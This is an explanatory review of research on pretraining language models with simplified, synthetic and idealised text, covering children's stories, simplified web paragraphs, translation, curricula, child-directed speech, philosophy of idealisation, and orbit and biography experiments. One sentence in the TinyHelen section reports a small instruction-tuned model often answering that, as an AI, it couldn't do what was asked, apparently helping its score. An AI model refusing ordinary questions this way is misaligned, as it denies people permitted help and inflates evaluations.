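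Eldan and Li trained models with 1 million to 33 million parameters on the stories. Some had a single transformer block, which is one round of the computation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Large models stack dozens of these blocks. The researchers compared their models with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from web pages. In one story, Alice comes home tired. In the continuations from three of the small models she goes to bed, while in GPT-2 XL's she goes "outside". In a harder example, Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is told no. In the continuation from a model with 33 million parameters, she asks her father for a cat. In the one from a model with 2.5 million, she asks her mother for a dog again, which is grammatical but ignores the mother's refusal.

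To grade the small models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, which usually stopped mid-sentence, and had the models continue them. GPT-4 graded each continuation as if a student had written it, marking its grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. The best continuations were several paragraphs long and had almost perfect grammar.

These grades measure fluency within a narrow kind of story. One published prompt, about a bowl of soup, shared no run of six tokens with the training data, so the model can't have copied a stored continuation of that exact wording. But the characters, sentence patterns and kind of plot all resembled those in the training data. The narrow range also makes the comparison with GPT-2 XL uneven, because that model's parameters have to cover politics, programming and many other subjects from the web. The grading doesn't test whether a model could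 use what it learned in other kinds of text.

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) offers a replacement for the TinyStories dataset, also fiction in simple language but with more varied grammar and syntax. In *Readability ≠ Learnability* (2025), Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick changed the vocabulary to test whether child-level wording had made the small models fluent. Many readers of *TinyStories* had assumed it had, although Eldan and Li never claimed this.

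Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used two versions of the same kind of prompt with another model, Llama 3.1, generating a billion tokens with each. They used one to generate children's stories and the other to generate stories for college-educated readers, with required words like "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". They then trained models with between 262,000 and 33 million parameters, each on one of these two sets, on *TinyStories*, or on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web text.

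The models trained on college-level stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on children's stories, and became coherent earlier in training. The models trained on FineWeb wrote less coherently. All the small models were coherent only on the kind of text they had trained on, which confirms the doubt about whether coherence transfers to other text. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the training data predicted coherence better than readability did. Stories written from a template repeat the same patterns, so a small model has less to learn.

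The readability experiment is well controlled because the same procedure produced both sets of stories. The evidence for n-grams is a correlation across a handful of datasets, and the story sets also differ from FineWeb in genre and range of subjects. Still, the result favours Eldan and Li's second explanation, that small models fail on web text because it is too varied.

### The same paragraphs in two wordings

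Stories can't show what happens to factual knowledge, because their events are invented. Velasco and Roque had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite two billion tokens of educational web pages in shorter sentences and more common words. The model rewrote one paragraph at a time because it tended to summarise anything longer. They removed paragraphs from both versions if they were too short or too long to rewrite, or if their length changed too much, so each remaining original has exactly one simplified version.

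The simplified corpus has 1.71 billion tokens and 2.76 million different words, compared with 5.23 million in the original. To check whether the meaning was preserved, the researchers computed a numerical representation of each paragraph and compared each original with its simplified version. In 79% of pairs, the similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same. The other pairs may have lost more of the original meaning. In one published pair, a writer recalls sitting in her office and regretting that she hadn't called someone's comments inappropriate, and the simplified version leaves out the office.

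Velasco and Roque trained six models of different sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, on each version. They first measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. As the models got smaller, perplexity rose faster on the original text than on the simplified text, with the sharpest rise at 28 million parameters. Plain wording, like the stories, is easier for a small model to predict.

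They then fine-tuned every model on seven language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also ran zero-shot tests, without further training. For each question, a program adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to each option's tokens and picks the option with the highest total. BLiMP and its supplement test grammar, mostly with pairs of sentences in which only one is correct. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, entity tracking tests whether a model can follow people and things through a text, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. Each cell shows the score after training on the original text, then the score after training on the simplified text.

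| Parameters | Fine-tuned average | BLiMP supplement | EWoK | Entity tracking | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28M | 67.4 / 67.1 | 55.9 / 57.5 | 52.8 / 52.7 | 16.2 / 18.8 | 33.3 / 31.9 |
| 58M | 67.9 / 68.3 | 59.0 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 53.8 | 26.4 / 18.4 | 39.1 / 33.6 |
| 79M | 68.9 / 68.8 | 60.5 / 61.6 | 54.1 / 53.1 | 28.9 / 20.7 | 38.8 / 38.1 |
| 124M | 68.9 / 69.7 | 62.6 / 63.3 | 54.1 / 54.0 | 25.1 / 21.8 | 38.1 / 38.9 |
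| 256M | 69.8 / 70.3 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 56.2 / 55.1 | 29.7 / 22.6 | 42.1 / 38.8 |
| 500M | 71.2 / 70.8 | 61.9 / 63.8 | 56.7 / 54.9 | 20.8 / 22.1 | 41.0 / 34.0 |

After fine-tuning, the average scores of the two versions never differ by more than 0.8 points. Pretraining clearly helped, because models trained on the tasks from random weights averaged only 61 to 63. So for these tasks, a model can get nearly all the benefit of pretraining from plainly worded text alone.

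Velasco and Roque interpret the zero-shot results as showing that simplified text favours linguistic knowledge, while the original text favours world knowledge and entity tracking. The evidence for the linguistic advantage comes from the BLiMP supplement, where models trained on simplified text score higher at all six sizes. On BLiMP itself, the scores are about equal (72.6 for simplified and 72.2 for original at 500 million parameters).

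The evidence on world knowledge is mixed. Models trained on the original text score higher on EWoK at five of six sizes, but by less than two points, on a test where guessing gives 50%. They also score higher on ARC-Easy at five sizes, by up to seven points. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, models trained on the simplified text score slightly higher at four sizes.

Entity tracking shows the largest gaps but is the hardest result to trust. From 58 to 256 million parameters, models trained on the original text score three to eight points higher than models trained on simplified text, which score close to the 20% expected from guessing. At 28 and 500 million parameters, the models trained on simplified text score higher. Each score comes from a single pretraining run (only the fine-tuning was repeated with different random seeds), so nobody knows how much a score would change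 if the same model were pretrained again.

If the gap in entity tracking is real, the missing detail could be the cause. A paragraph that no longer mentions the office gives a model one less thing to track. Under that explanation, the models got less practice mainly because the simplifier deleted details, rather than because it shortened words or sentences.

### Plain English in translation

The English study tests fluency on the web paragraphs and understanding on benchmarks, but not how well a model trained on plain text predicts ordinary text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) measures this in a setting where it has a practical use. Languages such as Indonesian and Tamil have too little text for large-scale pretraining, so developers can machine-translate English text into them, and simpler English should be easier to translate correctly.

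Velasco and Roque translated four billion tokens of English into Indonesian and Tamil, both in the original form and after the same Llama model had simplified them. They trained models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on each translation, then measured the loss on 200 million tokens written by native speakers. The models trained on translations of the simplified English had a higher loss in both languages and at all three sizes. The amount of text can't explain this, because the simplified translation was slightly shorter in Indonesian but slightly longer in Tamil. Velasco and Roque think the likely cause is the simplified text's smaller range of words and sentence structures.

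The disadvantage was less clear on other tests. On sentence pairs testing grammar, the models trained on the unsimplified translation scored as high or higher at every size, with the widest gap in Tamil at 124 million parameters (66.2% versus 61.3%). The Indonesian scores were all close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the fine-tuned tasks, neither version was consistently better and most differences were one or two points, much as in the English study.

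Further training on native text (one billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil) removed even the grammatical disadvantage. Models that had started from simplified English then scored higher in three of the six comparisons, and one of them had the best Tamil score, 76.0%. A model trained on a narrow range of wording seems able to learn what it missed if it later trains on ordinary text.

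Translation quality limits how far this result generalises. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, the Indonesian system scored 38.7 and the Tamil system 4.6. The simplifier also made mistakes, which became part of the models' training data. In one published example, it replaced instructions for adding text boxes with a request for output "free of grammatical errors and easy to read".

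### Simple text first

If plain text is easy to learn from and ordinary text can fill its gaps, a developer might train a model on plain text first. Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, argue for this by analogy with children, who hear simple language first. They collected 100 million tokens from web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, conversations, textbooks and code. GPT-4 then rewrote most of it using the 2,000 most common words and removed advertisements, links and scrambled text, leaving 71 million tokens.

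Yang and colleagues trained four kinds of network, each with about 14 million parameters, on the natural-language parts of the two corpora. All four averaged higher on a set of language tasks after training on the rewritten corpus, even though it was the smaller of the two. For example, a Llama-type network scored 75.3 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 72.3 after training on the other corpus.

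The comparison favours the rewritten text in several ways. Rewriting removed noise such as advertisements as well as difficult words, and removing the noise could help without any simplification. Yang and colleagues also rewrote the tests in the same plain style, which was unfamiliar to the models trained on the original text. They built the token vocabulary for all the models from the simplified corpus, including those trained on the original text.

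Some of the rewriting also goes beyond simplification. GPT-4 was told to replace each person's name with one from a short list, abbreviate the names of places and organisations, and make most dates vague. A headline about Barry Gibb re-recording the Bee Gees' songs became a line about "Mr. Benjamin" and friends singing old songs. A model can learn grammar from that line even though Mr. Benjamin doesn't exist. *TinyHelen* therefore provides evidence about basic language skill in very small models, but little about how well plain wording conveys facts.

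Even the models' language skill was slight. When Yang and colleagues trained the Llama-type models to follow instructions, the best one averaged 4.1 points out of 15. They think it beat the second-best partly because it often replied that, as an AI, it couldn't do what the question asked. They also trained a model with one million parameters on the easiest 5% of the text first, and added another 5% whenever its validation loss rose. This saved training steps and data when they ranked the text by how well a language model already predicted it.

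*Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) tests order more cleanly, reusing the paired English corpora. Every model was trained on the same paragraphs twice. The baseline got the original wording both times, while the others got each paragraph once in its original wording and once simplified, in different orders. The table gives average scores on five tasks after fine-tuning on all the available examples and on a much smaller set.

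| Schedule | 124M, all examples | 124M, small set | 256M, all examples | 256M, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original twice | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Both versions mixed | 71.1 | 64.8 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| Simplified, then original | 71.4 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Original, then simplified | 71.1 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 64.8 |

Starting with simplified text worked best for the smaller model, but beat mixing by at most 0.4 points. Mixing worked best for the larger model. Each schedule had only one pretraining run, so the differences between schedules are too small to support a general rule about order. The larger model's gain of nearly two points from adding simplified text is more convincing.

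That gain may come from paraphrasing rather than simplicity. The baseline model trained on the same paragraphs twice, while the others trained on two wordings of each, and an equally difficult second wording might have helped as much. Roque and Velasco themselves suggest that the larger model had more capacity to benefit from paraphrases. A fifth schedule, with the original text followed by an equally difficult paraphrase, would test this.

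These results also cast doubt on the earlier finding about entity tracking. At 124 million parameters, the model that finished training on simplified text scored 36.9 on the entity tracking test, compared with 22.4 for the model trained only on the original text. If plain wording damaged the ability to follow people and things through a text, the first model should have scored lower.

An older experiment suggests that training on simple text first can speed up later training without improving the final result. For *SimpleBooks*, Nguyen (2019) selected 1,573 out-of-copyright books, mostly for children, that reuse a small vocabulary. She trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) on these books, then continued training them on Wikipedia articles. They improved faster on Wikipedia than vectors that started from random values, but both ended with a similar loss.

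### Speech to children

Children hear tens of millions of words in their early years, while developers train large models on trillions. Children may need fewer words partly because adults speak to them in short sentences and repeat themselves often. Velasco and Roque cite a 2021 study by Huebner and colleagues in which a small model trained on speech to children matched larger models on grammar tests.

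Later work doesn't show a general advantage for child-directed language. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) found no consistent benefit across English, French and German, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a survey and collection of child-level text in many languages. *BabyBabelLM* also describes a German study in which complex constructions helped models learn syntax and sentence fragments helped them learn words. On this evidence, simple input may help models learn vocabulary but leave them somewhat worse at grammar.

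Transcripts of child-directed speech are scarce. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), CHILDES, the main archive, contains only about 29 million words of English. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) created TinyDialogues, a synthetic corpus of about the same size, to compare with the real transcripts. They kept the children's words in the transcripts because the adults' replies make little sense without them.

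Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of speech recorded in children's homes. They trained nine models for each of 16 children, 144 in total, using 100,000 words per model. They then tested how well each model predicted unseen speech from its own child's home and from the other homes. They measured the error in bits per word, where one bit less means that a model gives the actual word twice the probability on average.

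Models predicted words from their own child's home better than words from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word, and this advantage held for all 16 children. About 95% of it came from the 6% of tested words that were missing from the model's training text, such as names, household terms and words for rare objects. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words produced almost the same pattern of similarity between homes (a correlation of 0.91). Each model had mostly learned one household's vocabulary and set phrases, and grammar scores varied little from child to child.

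In a second experiment, the 100,000 words came from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Models trained on words from more children were better at predicting speech pooled from all the homes. They improved by 0.124 bits for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of children, or about 0.36 bits from one child to 18. Grammar showed no clear trend, but 100,000 words may be too few for differences in grammar to appear, so this is weaker evidence about grammar than about vocabulary.

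The BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words, but its rankings are weak evidence about the value of simple text because it mainly compares ways of learning. *BabyBabelLM* notes that only 39% of the official training text in the first challenge was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. The advances in the challenge came from changing the training objective. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model that fills in hidden words, with a method for changing which words to hide as training proceeds. Other strong entries combined this objective with next-token prediction.

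The competition is now moving beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 teams entered 28 models in a separate contest with a limit of 102 million Chinese words.

### Wording or coverage

Velasco and Roque suggest that "knowledge coverage may matter more" than the complexity of the text, where coverage means which facts and subjects a corpus contains. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they held the content as constant as they could. It shows that wording made little difference to the fine-tuned tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect of coverage.

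They also cite a 2023 comparison by Agrawal and Singh, in which models trained on harder text such as Wikipedia beat models trained on easier text such as children's books. Wikipedia has more complex wording but also covers far more subjects, and either could be the reason. Feng and Frank's households provide more direct evidence that coverage matters for prediction, since nearly all of the advantage came from whether a word had appeared in a model's training text. However, this is evidence about vocabulary, and a model can learn a word without learning any facts about the thing it names.

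Broad coverage also hurts very small models. *TinyStories* and Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's college-level stories both produced fluent models by narrowing the range of material, while the same small networks struggled with web text. How broad the content should be therefore probably depends on the network's size, and a result at 30 million parameters may not hold at 500 million.

Researchers could separate the two factors by varying both in one experiment. They could start with a large set of paragraphs that each state one checkable fact, and use it to build four corpora with the same number of paragraphs.

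| | Ordinary wording | Simplified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Broad coverage | All facts, one paragraph each | All facts, one paragraph each |
| Narrow coverage | Half the facts, two paraphrases each | Half the facts, two paraphrases each |

Before training, someone would have to check that every simplified paragraph still states the original fact. Otherwise, the effect of a lost fact would be mistaken for an effect of wording, which may have happened with the science questions in ARC-Easy. Several models of each size should be trained on each corpus from different random starts. The tests should use both plain and ordinary wording, so that no model benefits from a familiar style.

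If coverage matters more for general language understanding, models trained on the broad corpora should score higher on the fine-tuned tasks in both wordings, and the gap between broad and narrow corpora should be larger than the gap between ordinary and simplified text. Questions about facts missing from the narrow corpora wouldn't test this, since any model will do badly on facts absent from its training data. If wording matters more, the gap between ordinary and simplified text should be the larger one. Simplified wording might also help only when coverage is broad, because it leaves a small network more capacity for the facts.

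The experiment could also measure a practical advantage of simplification. Velasco and Roque's simplified paragraphs used about 15% fewer tokens, so a developer training on a fixed number of tokens could include about 17% more paragraphs. If coverage matters most, plain text might produce the better model because it leaves room for more facts.

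## What models learn from idealised text

Idealised text leaves out part of the truth, as simplified text does, but it also contains something false. A model that learned it perfectly would therefore give wrong answers to some questions. Could it still understand the subject? Philosophers of science ask the same question about people, because physics, biology and economics all rely on descriptions that experts know to be false.

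### Can a falsehood give understanding?

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that a deliberately inaccurate representation can give access to something true because of its inaccuracy. She calls such a representation a felicitous falsehood. One of her examples is a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Physicists treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and ignore gravity, and the resulting equations show why different liquids take the same shape as they break. Elgin claims that a complete calculation wouldn't show this, even to someone who could carry it out, because the details of each tap and liquid would hide the common pattern.

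An idealisation helps only people who read it correctly. Diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long ellipse, although the real orbit's longest and shortest diameters are almost equal. Elgin explains that such a diagram represents the orbit as an ellipse but does not represent its exact shape. Someone who took it literally could conclude that the Earth is far closer to the Sun in some months than in others. On her account, using a model correctly includes knowing which conclusions can be drawn from it and which cannot. By the same standard, a language model trained on the pendulum formula should use it to compare a short pendulum with a long one, but not to compare a narrow swing with a very wide one.

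Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reply that only the approximately true parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding. They discuss the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is pressure, V volume, N the number of molecules, k a constant and T temperature. Its derivation assumes that the molecules don't affect one another, which is false. A more accurate equation adds corrections:

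PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The term with B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for interactions between three, and so on. In a hot gas at low density, V is so large that the corrections almost vanish, which leaves the simple law. Someone who starts from the accurate equation can therefore learn everything they could learn from the ideal gas law, including that the interactions hardly matter under these conditions. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the false assumption is only a convenience, which makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what matters.

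They also argue that a falsehood doesn't gain this kind of value just by helping someone reach a truth. They imagine people who can't grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases unless they believe that gas particles are a community that has banished him. The belief helps these people, but it contains no insight into gases. Similarly, a false sentence in a training set might raise a model's test score without teaching it anything true about the subject.

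The pendulum formula has corrections of the same kind. If θ is the starting angle in radians, the period is

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

The factor √(L/g) multiplies the whole series for the pendulum's period, so length has the same effect at any given angle. The mass of the bob doesn't appear in the series. Only the claim that the width of the swing makes no difference is false. By Sullivan and Khalifa's standard, a model would understand pendulums to the extent that it had learned the parts that remain true after the correction. An examiner should therefore score questions about length, mass and width separately.

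In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik sides with Elgin against veritism, the view that explanation and understanding require truth. She separates the ideal gas law, which should be approximately true of the gases it explains, from the assumption that molecules don't interact, which needn't be. She thinks the false assumption is informative because it indicates that the interactions don't disturb the pattern being explained. She also notes that scientists keep using idealised explanations after more accurate ones become available. Sullivan and Khalifa can explain this too, since they regard idealisations as conveniences, and an idealisation can remain convenient when a more accurate explanation exists.

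Part of this disagreement could be tested on language models. Researchers could train one model on pendulum periods from the simple formula and another on exact periods for swings of many widths, then compare how many examples each needs to learn how length affects the period. If the first model needed fewer, the false formula would have helped it learn something true. The philosophers could still disagree about whether that help was more than a convenience.

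A third position is that falsehoods such as idealisations can enable understanding, but only the truths people extract from them are part of what they understand. Lawler (2019) holds this position in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* (2021) interprets Elgin's own view similarly, with falsehoods giving access to the partial truths that models contain.

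In *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, Spagnesi calls this approach the Derivation Thesis and raises a problem for it. A community that explains human behaviour by astrology might arrive at correct explanations by luck. It would have derived truths from a false model, but it wouldn't understand human behaviour. Spagnesi answers that scientists use a good model as a standard, compare real cases with it and learn from the differences.

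This suggests a harder test for a trained model than asking it for the formula. Suppose a one-metre pendulum has a measured period of 2.04 seconds, but the formula gives 2.01. A model that could use the formula as a standard would try to explain the difference and might suggest a swing of about 30 degrees. A model that had only memorised the formula might treat the measurement as a mistake. The astrology example is also a reason to ask many questions, since a model with the wrong rule can get a few right by luck.

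### Testing beyond small angles

The pendulum is a convenient test case because the error in its formula is easy to calculate. The table is for a one-metre pendulum, for which the formula gives 2.006 seconds at every angle. The correct periods are calculated without the small-angle assumption but keep the formula's other assumptions.

| Starting angle | Correct period | Longer than the formula's value by |
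|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.010 s | 0.2% |
| 30° | 2.041 s | 1.7% |
| 45° | 2.086 s | 4.0% |
| 60° | 2.153 s | 7.3% |
| 90° | 2.368 s | 18.0% |

A test with a pendulum released from 10 degrees can hardly distinguish a model that has learned the simple formula from one that has learned the exact law. For a one-metre pendulum, both laws give a period of 2.01 seconds to two decimal places. If periods are rounded this way in the training text, and it covers only one-metre pendulums released from 10 degrees or less, the text would be the same under either law, so a model can't learn the difference from it.

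At 90 degrees the possible answers are easy to tell apart. A model that answers 2.01 seconds matches the idealised text but is wrong about the pendulum. A model that answers about 2.37 seconds has learned the exact law or a good correction. A third might answer that the formula doesn't apply to such a wide swing and that the true period is longer. That answer is less precise, but it meets Elgin's standard because it identifies where the formula stops working.

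Arithmetic mistakes could confuse the results, so an examiner should also ask a question that needs no calculation. If two one-metre pendulums are released together, one from 10 degrees and the other from 80, which completes a full swing first? According to the formula they tie, but the one released from 10 degrees actually finishes first. A model might recite the warning about small angles and still predict a tie. That would be brittle output, because the model has learned the warning as a phrase and can't apply it.

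A large language model could answer these questions correctly from its pretraining, whatever the idealised text taught it. To find out what idealised text can teach, researchers need to train a model from scratch on that text alone.

### A model trained on simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict where a planet would be without explaining why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and a force of gravity,

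F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, which is small because planets are much lighter than their sun. This is an idealisation, like the frictionless pendulum. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens.

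The model predicted the orbits of unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how well predictions match the actual values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newton's law by fine-tuning it on small new tasks and examining how it generalised. A few examples always fit many rules, so a learner's guesses about new cases show which rules it tends towards. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe, although it uses the model's outputs rather than its internal activations.

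Researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset. In every dataset, the right answer depended only on the planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine its motion in Newtonian mechanics. If the model had organised orbits by state, it should have made similar predictions for similar states. But it often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

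In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. They trained it on orbits from our own solar system, with the correct force given at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. The task was possible with so few examples, because a simple program given the true states predicted the forces well by comparing each point with the two most similar examples.

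The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't contain the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to predictions made from the true states, it found Newton's law every time.

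Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the search returns a formula even when the predictions have no simple relation to mass and distance, and that formula can easily differ from sample to sample. The model's force predictions are poor whether or not this interpretation is right.

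A small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, so one could also object that the model couldn't have learned the mass from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay the same within a system, so the model only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave it an easier version of the test. Its predictions followed the formula F ∝ m₁/e^r, in which the force at least falls with distance, but not as Newton's law requires.

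In the same study, an experiment with the board game Othello suggests what a model may learn instead of the underlying rule. The researchers trained networks on lists of moves, then fine-tuned some of them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting a legal next move doesn't require knowing the whole board, so a network can treat two boards with the same legal moves as equivalent and still predict moves almost as well.

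This shortcut failed on new tasks that depended on the board. One score measured how consistently a network gave the same answer for move lists that led to the same board, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 scored by one without that training.

### Ellipses and forces

The ellipse could be a similar shortcut for orbits. The simulated planets don't pull on each other, so every orbit is an ellipse, and a network that continues the ellipse can predict positions as well as one that calculates forces. Real planets depart slightly from their ellipses because of these pulls. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because its pull had moved Uranus away from its predicted path. The simulation left out these disturbances, which would have made the force law more useful than the ellipse.

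In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined why the orbit model failed and found a problem with its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn during training that neighbouring bins are close together in space. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, the best linear reconstruction of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. A network with such an inaccurate representation of space can't accurately calculate distances, or the forces that depend on them.

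Using fewer bins was the most effective way to improve the map. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues fitted an equation that implies doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much training data for an equally good map. They then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up as the network predicted one position after another, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With the best settings, this version predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins.

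Neither change was enough to produce Newton's law. The context length, here the number of past positions the network could use, mattered most. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to find the force on the planet and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
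| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The physics helps to explain this. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun. A network given only two positions already has the first two terms, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to the whole path without needing the force.

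The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a network by its prediction error would therefore favour one that fits an ellipse over one that uses the force law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would handle unfamiliar situations better. Adding a second planet heavy enough to disturb the first would test this directly.

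There are other reasons for caution. All the planets in these simulations orbit a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. The data also has a single time interval, whereas Vafa and colleagues used two. And the probes show that the network's activations contain information about the force, but not that the network uses it to make predictions.

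Liu and colleagues' remedy is hard to apply to language. They knew in advance that two positions are enough to predict an orbit, but a language model limited to two tokens of context couldn't follow a sentence. Anyone who wants a language model to learn a rule from text will probably have to change the text instead.

### When a model can use the facts it has stored

The orbit experiments concern a general rule, but much idealised text consists of separate facts. The difficulty with these is getting the model to use them outside the sentences in which they appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, studied this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gives the person's date and city of birth, university, main subject, employer and place of work.

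The biographies are unrealistically simple. Everyone has one employer, and a person's birthplace, education and workplace are unrelated. This suits an experiment on memory because the model can't guess a person's university from her birthplace. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) gives the example of Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

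Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of a group of people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about some of those people, and tested whether they could answer the same kinds of question about the rest. Some models were trained on only one version of each biography, while others were trained on several versions with different wording, the sentences in random order, or the person's full name in place of "he" or "she".

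In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), models that had read a single version of each biography answered 9.7% of the questions correctly on average. Models that had read five versions of each, with the sentences shuffled, answered more than 96.6% correctly, although all the models had read the same facts about each person.

A likely reason is that a single version of each biography allows a shortcut. By the time the model reaches Forger's employer, it has read her date and place of birth, her university and her subject. With 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, each date belongs to only one or two people on average, and the city of birth usually distinguishes them. The model can predict the employer from these details without connecting it to her name, but a question that gives only the name leaves them out. In shuffled biographies the employer sometimes comes first,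 so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

It also matters when the questions appear in training. When the researchers mixed questions and answers about some people into pretraining, the models answered more than 85% of the test questions correctly, even with only one biography per person. *Part 3.2* compares this to studying for a test, because the model first learns the facts from the questions. The biographies alone had not been enough, and a developer can't write practice questions for every kind of fact in a corpus.

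Later work uses even more variation. The 2024 part of the series has 50 sentence templates for each of the six attributes, and the attributes can appear in any order, so each person has more than 11 trillion possible biographies. In another version, a language model writes each biography 40 times. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also uses artificial biographies and stresses that a model needs enough variation in wording to acquire knowledge rather than just memorise text. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a more varied set of synthetic documents greatly improved answers to indirect questions.

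The 2025 study uses biographies because none of their facts follows from another, which separates recall from reasoning. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether varied wording helps a model learn a rule. A thousand paraphrases of "a pendulum's period doesn't depend on the width of its swing" might make the claim easier to use, but they would contain no evidence of its limits.

### Synthetic textbooks

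Developers are interested in a more natural kind of clean text for pretraining. A language model can produce it by rewriting web pages in better prose or by using them as the starting point for textbook-style explanations. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares both methods with a baseline of unfiltered web text. A model with about seven billion parameters generates the synthetic text from samples of the same web pages. Each training set is entirely natural, entirely synthetic, or one third of one kind and two thirds of the other.

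Sampling from the same web pages makes the comparison fairer, because the synthetic text isn't based on better sources. But as in the *TinyHelen* experiment, a better score for the rewritten text could come from removing noise as well as from the style. The model that writes the textbooks may also add facts from its pretraining that weren't on the page.

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) examines how much a model gains from more synthetic text. Its system, SynthLLM, turns existing pretraining text into varied synthetic datasets, and the experiments focus on mathematics. Performance improved along a predictable curve, and the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models approached their best performance with less text. A model with eight billion parameters peaked at one trillion tokens, while one with three billion needed four trillion.

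Mathematics suits idealised text because an equation in a maths exercise doesn't have to approximate anything in the world. A correct solution therefore doesn't depend on unstated conditions, such as a pendulum having little friction and a small swing. Good results in mathematics don't show that physics textbooks written in the same way would teach a model the conditions under which their formulas fail.

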